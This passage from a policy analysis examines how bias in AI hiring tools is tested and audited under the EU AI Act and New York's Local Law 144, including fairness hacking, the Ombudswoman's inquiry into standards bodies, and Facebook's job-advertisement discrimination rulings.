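| Metric | Describes several | The organisation chooses | The provider chooses and justifies one for each risk |
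| Tolerance | No required value | The organisation sets it before evaluation | The provider sets it before testing |
| Presumption under the Act | No | No | Only if the Commission cites the final standard |

The rule on setting tolerances in advance therefore predates the draft. The draft mainly adds the link to the Charter, a separate metric for each risk, and the provider's burden of showing that the system is acceptable. The draft may also apply to more kinds of software than TS 12791, which covers only classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting a number). TS 12791 covers a tool that accepts or rejects CVs, but not one that summarises them.

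### Should technical committees decide what is fair?

Davis and Schmidt (2025) make the most direct criticism in *Standardised bias?*, arguing that the Act hands difficult questions of value, such as how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. A committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer these questions itself. If it instead seeks agreement among groups with different interests, it may never find any, because even specialists disagree about what bias is. The resulting standards could be too vague to guide providers or too rigid for the variety of AI systems.

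The bias draft avoids rigidity by letting the provider choose the metric and the tolerance. The problem of legitimacy remains, because the provider is a private company with a financial interest. The committee also made some value judgements of its own when it chose which list of groups to start from, decided who has to prove what, and made outcome tests optional.

There is still a reasonable case for using standards. Davis and Schmidt accept that legislators cannot supply every answer in a fast-moving field, and that standards give companies legal certainty. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires engineers and industry experience, and that private companies are the main users of those specifications. This is convincing for questions such as how to calculate an error rate, but less so for how many qualified women a hiring tool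 may overlook, because engineers have no special authority on that.

There is no obvious alternative to relying on standards bodies, since no single tolerance set in the Act would suit both hiring tools and fraud detectors. Davis and Schmidt concede that it is easier to criticise lawmakers for this reliance than to find a solution within the Act's framework.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The European Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

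That figure comes from a voluntary survey. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people responded, and cautions that the answers may not be representative. The figure also counts independent experts in the same half as civil society, and it does not measure influence. A company that pays several employees to attend every meeting will usually shape a text more than a volunteer who attends a few. Outsiders cannot check either side's claim because JTC 21 does not publish its members' affiliations.

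ETUC, which represents trade unions, leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has experts in all the working groups. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, and Algorithm Audit, which investigated the Dutch student-grant checks, also participate actively. The EU helps fund some of this work through grants for standards in all fields, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such organisations to contribute.

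The unions also see value in the process. In CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, ETUC calls the progress on two of the standards a "significant contribution" to implementing the Act. Unions have a practical reason to participate because employers will use many of these systems on workers and job applicants.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry into the complaint in September 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the standards bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

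The legal dispute concerns how much of the process should be public. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards it has cited, which now include EN 18286. But it argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

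Anjinho replied in a letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest extends to such documents. For the bias standard, these documents could show who wanted outcome tests to be mandatory, who objected, and what reasons they gave, whereas the final standard will show only the result.

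Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and offered a series of suggestions. The announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put the request for transparency in its headline. The Ombudswoman cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission itself has limited control over private organisations' minutes.

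### If the bias standard is late

EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation, including the failed vote. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard around October 2027, less than two months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Another failed vote or a critical review by the Commission could easily delay the citation until after the rules apply.

The deadline for providers does not depend on the standard. Most can still assess their own systems, but they will have to justify their methods directly from the Act. They have several sources to work with:

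- **The draft itself.** It has no legal effect and may change. CEN-CENELEC's *oSIST prEN 18228:2026* (2026), a sample of the risk management draft, carries a warning to that effect. But a provider that identifies its groups and dates its tolerances now is unlikely to waste the work.
- **TS 12791.** Following it creates no presumption, but would show that the provider used a recognised method. CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024) gives the European edition an initial validity of three years from its adoption in October 2024, so providers should check whether it is still current when the rules start.
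- **Article 42.** This creates a presumption without any standard. It applies if the provider trained and tested the system on data that reflect the setting in which it will be used. The presumption covers only Article 10(4), on suiting the data to that setting, and does not extend to the duty to look for bias.
- **Commission guidance.** The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it could issue guidance to fill gaps. Guidance may influence authorities but does not create a presumption.

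The Commission could also write its own rules, called common specifications, which create the same presumption as a cited standard. In February it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

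## Selective reporting and checks by outsiders

Most providers of hiring tools will choose their own bias tests, run them and write up the results, whether or not a standard has been finished. A provider can mislead readers with accurate numbers by looking at many results and reporting only the best.

The provider of the CV-screening tool could report that qualified men and women have the same 80% chance of selection, and omit the overall selection rates of 45% and 38%. In the maternity leave example, it could report equal rates for men and women and leave out the 80 women of whom the tool selected only 5%. It could also drop one employer's applications from the test as untypical, or publish results for a version it no longer sells.

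A provider can also make a tool look fairer than it is by repeating a test until it gives a good result. Suppose the tool really selects 80% of qualified men and 72% of qualified women. A test on 300 qualified men and 160 qualified women will show a gap of less than 5 percentage points about 24% of the time. If the provider draws five separate samples of this size and reports the best result, the chance rises to about 74%. Equivalence tests are harder to cheat in this way, but it is still possible. A tool with a gap exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing one such test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

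### Research on fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company usually wants the opposite, a result with no significant gap, and can get one by changing which groups it analyses or searching for a favourable metric.

To demonstrate both methods, Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on an American survey to predict how much medical care people use. They compared the results by race on 12 metrics. The model appeared biased against white people on four metrics and against Black people on the other eight.

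The survey also recorded many other characteristics, such as whether someone was widowed. When race was analysed alone, the racial gap in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points and statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. A Bonferroni correction for all 134 characteristics widened the interval to −9.3 to 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant. A company that was asked only about race could add the other 133 characteristics just to make the gap statistically insignificant.

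Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, showed that a company doesn't even need to change the metric. They built 61,440 models to predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and evaluated each model in 28 ways without altering its predictions. The evaluations differed in three respects:

- whether they compared white people with everyone else or compared every racial group separately;
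- whether they included the smallest groups;
- which of seven test populations they used, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens only.

The score was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical spread scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and 0 in the most favorable one.

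These figures probably exaggerate what the provider of a hiring tool could achieve. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, so a few people can move its rate from 0% to 100%. Confidence intervals would show that many of the extreme scores are noise. Still, the study gives authorities good reason to ask how a provider chose its groups and test population, as well as its metric.

Other researchers have studied companies that manipulate what an auditor sees. A company could answer an auditor's queries with a fairer model than the one its customers use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. An auditor cannot rule this out by sending queries alone, but can compare the answers with records of real decisions.

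### Do the remedies work?

The most common proposal is to fix the metric, groups and tolerance before the test. Article 9(8) and the draft standard's bias profile require this for metrics and tolerances. But a provider could run the test privately and write the plan after seeing the results, and a date in its own file does little to prevent this. Depositing the plan with an outside body before anyone collects the test data would be safer. That body would have to disclose every plan it receives, or the provider could deposit ten and later show only one. Even then, a provider could choose a metric that it expects its tool to pass.

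Another remedy, proposed by Simson and colleagues, is to publish the results of all plausible combinations of analysis choices. If the provider of the CV tool used five metrics, four ways of grouping applicants and three cut-offs, it would report 60 results. Readers could then see whether the advertised result was typical. But the provider would still decide which combinations are plausible, and it could fill the list with favourable ones. Meding and Hagendorff worry that reporting every metric could confuse readers, because the metrics contradict each other. They recommend that anyone who does so explain why they disregarded some of the results.

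Independent test data are the strongest protection, because the provider cannot select the applicants or tune the tool to them. An outside body would hold the CVs and run the tool itself. It would need to limit attempts, since a provider that may try five versions has the same advantage as one that draws five samples. It would also need CVs for many kinds of job, and people to judge who is qualified. For ethnicity and disability, it would have to recruit its own volunteers, because Article 4a bars providers from passing on such data.

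### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor reports selection rates by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio.

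Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these documents as job applicants would, for up to half an hour per employer. In autumn 2023 the students checked 391 employers. Only 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The researchers give seven possible reasons why an employer might have published nothing that the students could find:

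- It uses no such tool.
- It does not know about the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It informs applicants by email or post.
- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, so they cannot say how many employers broke the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because coverage depends on how much weight they give the tool's output. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

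The published results also looked suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the American four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit but did not publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but employers have an incentive to do so, because a published low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

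### What the audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. More than half included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every bad result. Data quality was the larger problem. About one in six audit reports used artificial test data instead of real applicants' records, and some of these data were useless. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

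In 83% of the audits, information on sex or ethnicity was missing for some applicants. The CV tool's published ratio would be 0.84, but suppose that another 100 applicants, all women, had not stated their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 152 out of 500, or 30.4%, and the ratio would be 0.68. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the New York audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing information had the same mix of groups as the others.

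The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and another's selects 30% of men and 50% of women. If the two employers have equal numbers of male applicants and equal numbers of female applicants, the combined selection rate is 40% for each sex, and the ratio is 1. Combining different jobs can hide gaps in the same way. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

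### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, DCWP said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and described its approach as "education-first".

A December 2025 review by the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The most detailed summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found very few breaches, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's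 complaints line never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP had trouble detecting breaches by employers that did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. Complaints are least likely to reveal these employers, because their applicants may not know that software screened them.

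DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for breaches without a complaint. That position may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and a research division, and the firm expects stricter enforcement, including on automated decision-making.

### Which lessons apply to the EU?

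Given New York's experience, EU authorities should be wary of relying on complaints. Like New York, the EU lets companies initially decide whether the rules cover them. The risk of null compliance is smaller in the EU, though, because a provider that declares a listed system not high-risk must register it. A company that wrongly decides its product is not AI would still leave no record.

Missing data will be a greater problem in the EU, where employers seldom record ethnicity. Providers there should also report results for each large customer or type of job, not only combined figures.

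Local Law 144 has other weaknesses that the AI Act does not share. The city put the duty on employers, who often cannot inspect how the software works, while the AI Act puts most duties on the provider. New York only requires employers to publish the results, however bad, whereas the Act requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

The Act does not require providers to publish their bias tests. Providers therefore have less reason to fear that honest testing will lead to lawsuits, but researchers will not be able to collect and compare the results as Gerchick and colleagues did. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive that keeps old audits, because some employers in New York replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. The EU database of high-risk systems could host such an archive, but the Act does not provide for one.

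### Who can see the evidence under the AI Act

| Who | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and the training, validation and testing data; source code if other checks are not enough | Staff and expertise |
| Bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Documentation created under the Act | Must go through the market surveillance authority |
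| Deployer | Instructions for use and its own logs | No general right to the test reports |
| Affected person | An explanation of the decision in their own case | No comparison with other people |
| The public | The entry in the EU database, including the instructions for use in most areas | No test reports |

The instructions in the last row are useful because they may contain results for specific groups. Journalists and applicants could find these results in the database, but only the ones the provider chose to include.

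Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation they need for their work. In the 2024 version, they could request it directly from a company. Since the Digital Omnibus, they must send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer if it does not already have them. Companies now deal with one authority instead of several, but an equality body depends on that authority's speed and cooperation. If the documents do not settle whether there was an infringement, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. This may be the equality body's most valuable power, because a new test does not depend on the provider's choice of results.

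Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A woman rejected by the CV tool might learn that she scored 54 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that a career break lowered her score. She would not learn how many other women lost points for the same reason, and she needs that information to show indirect discrimination.

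The GDPR gives a similar right for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrecy. The company must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This right also covers only the individual's own case.

### Facebook's job advertisements

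Outsiders can sometimes find bias without any of these rights. In 2021, Global Witness, a campaign group, bought Facebook advertisements for real vacancies in the United Kingdom and let Facebook decide who saw them. Men were 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women were 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the group found similar stereotypes in the Netherlands and five other countries.

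The test was possible because Facebook shows advertisers how many men and women saw an advertisement. The test covered only a few jobs and could not show why the algorithm chose these users. But differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, and Meta has the data to offer another explanation.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. According to Dotto, the Institute found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. On 10 October the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Global Witness and two French women's groups had brought that case (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).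 Neither the Institute nor the Défenseur des droits can force Meta to change its system.

Meta rejected the French decision. It had responded to the earlier findings by saying that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender and Facebook's own delivery system produced the difference. Meta's American settlement on housing advertisements also shows that the company can measure and reduce such gaps.

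Annex III expressly includes systems that place targeted job advertisements, so a new system of this kind will be high-risk from December 2027. Outsiders can test such systems because anyone can buy an advertisement. CV tools are harder for them to test because only customers can use most hiring software, and providers do not show outsiders which applicants the software rejected.

### Self-assessment or outside audit?

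Letting providers assess themselves has practical advantages. They know the system best and can test every update, while an outside auditor may come once a year. They also already have the data, whereas Holstege and colleagues list restricted access to data among the obstacles auditors face, along with uncertainty about the right metric. A small company may not be able to afford an audit, and a shortage of qualified auditors could delay useful products.

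Outside auditors also need criteria to check against. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules largely left auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Without fixed criteria, a compulsory audit only moves these choices from one private company to another. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) therefore proposes audits against criteria set in advance, as in financial auditing.

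The main argument for outside audits is that a provider profits from passing its own test and can keep failed attempts to itself. This is a serious problem for hiring tools, because job applicants, whom the test should protect, cannot choose another product. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

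New York's experience is better evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, with no minimum standard and little enforcement, than against compulsory audits, which it is often used to oppose. An experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this view. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully than those hired by the factories in the usual way, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

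The EU could combine the two approaches by keeping self-assessment and having authorities appoint auditors to retest a random selection of hiring tools. The auditors would use independent CVs and could demand records of every test the provider ran. If an authority selected 10% of the tools each year, a tool sold for five years would have a 41% chance of being audited at least once. Market surveillance authorities already have the power to check products on their own initiative, so the main obstacle is the cost of auditors and test data.
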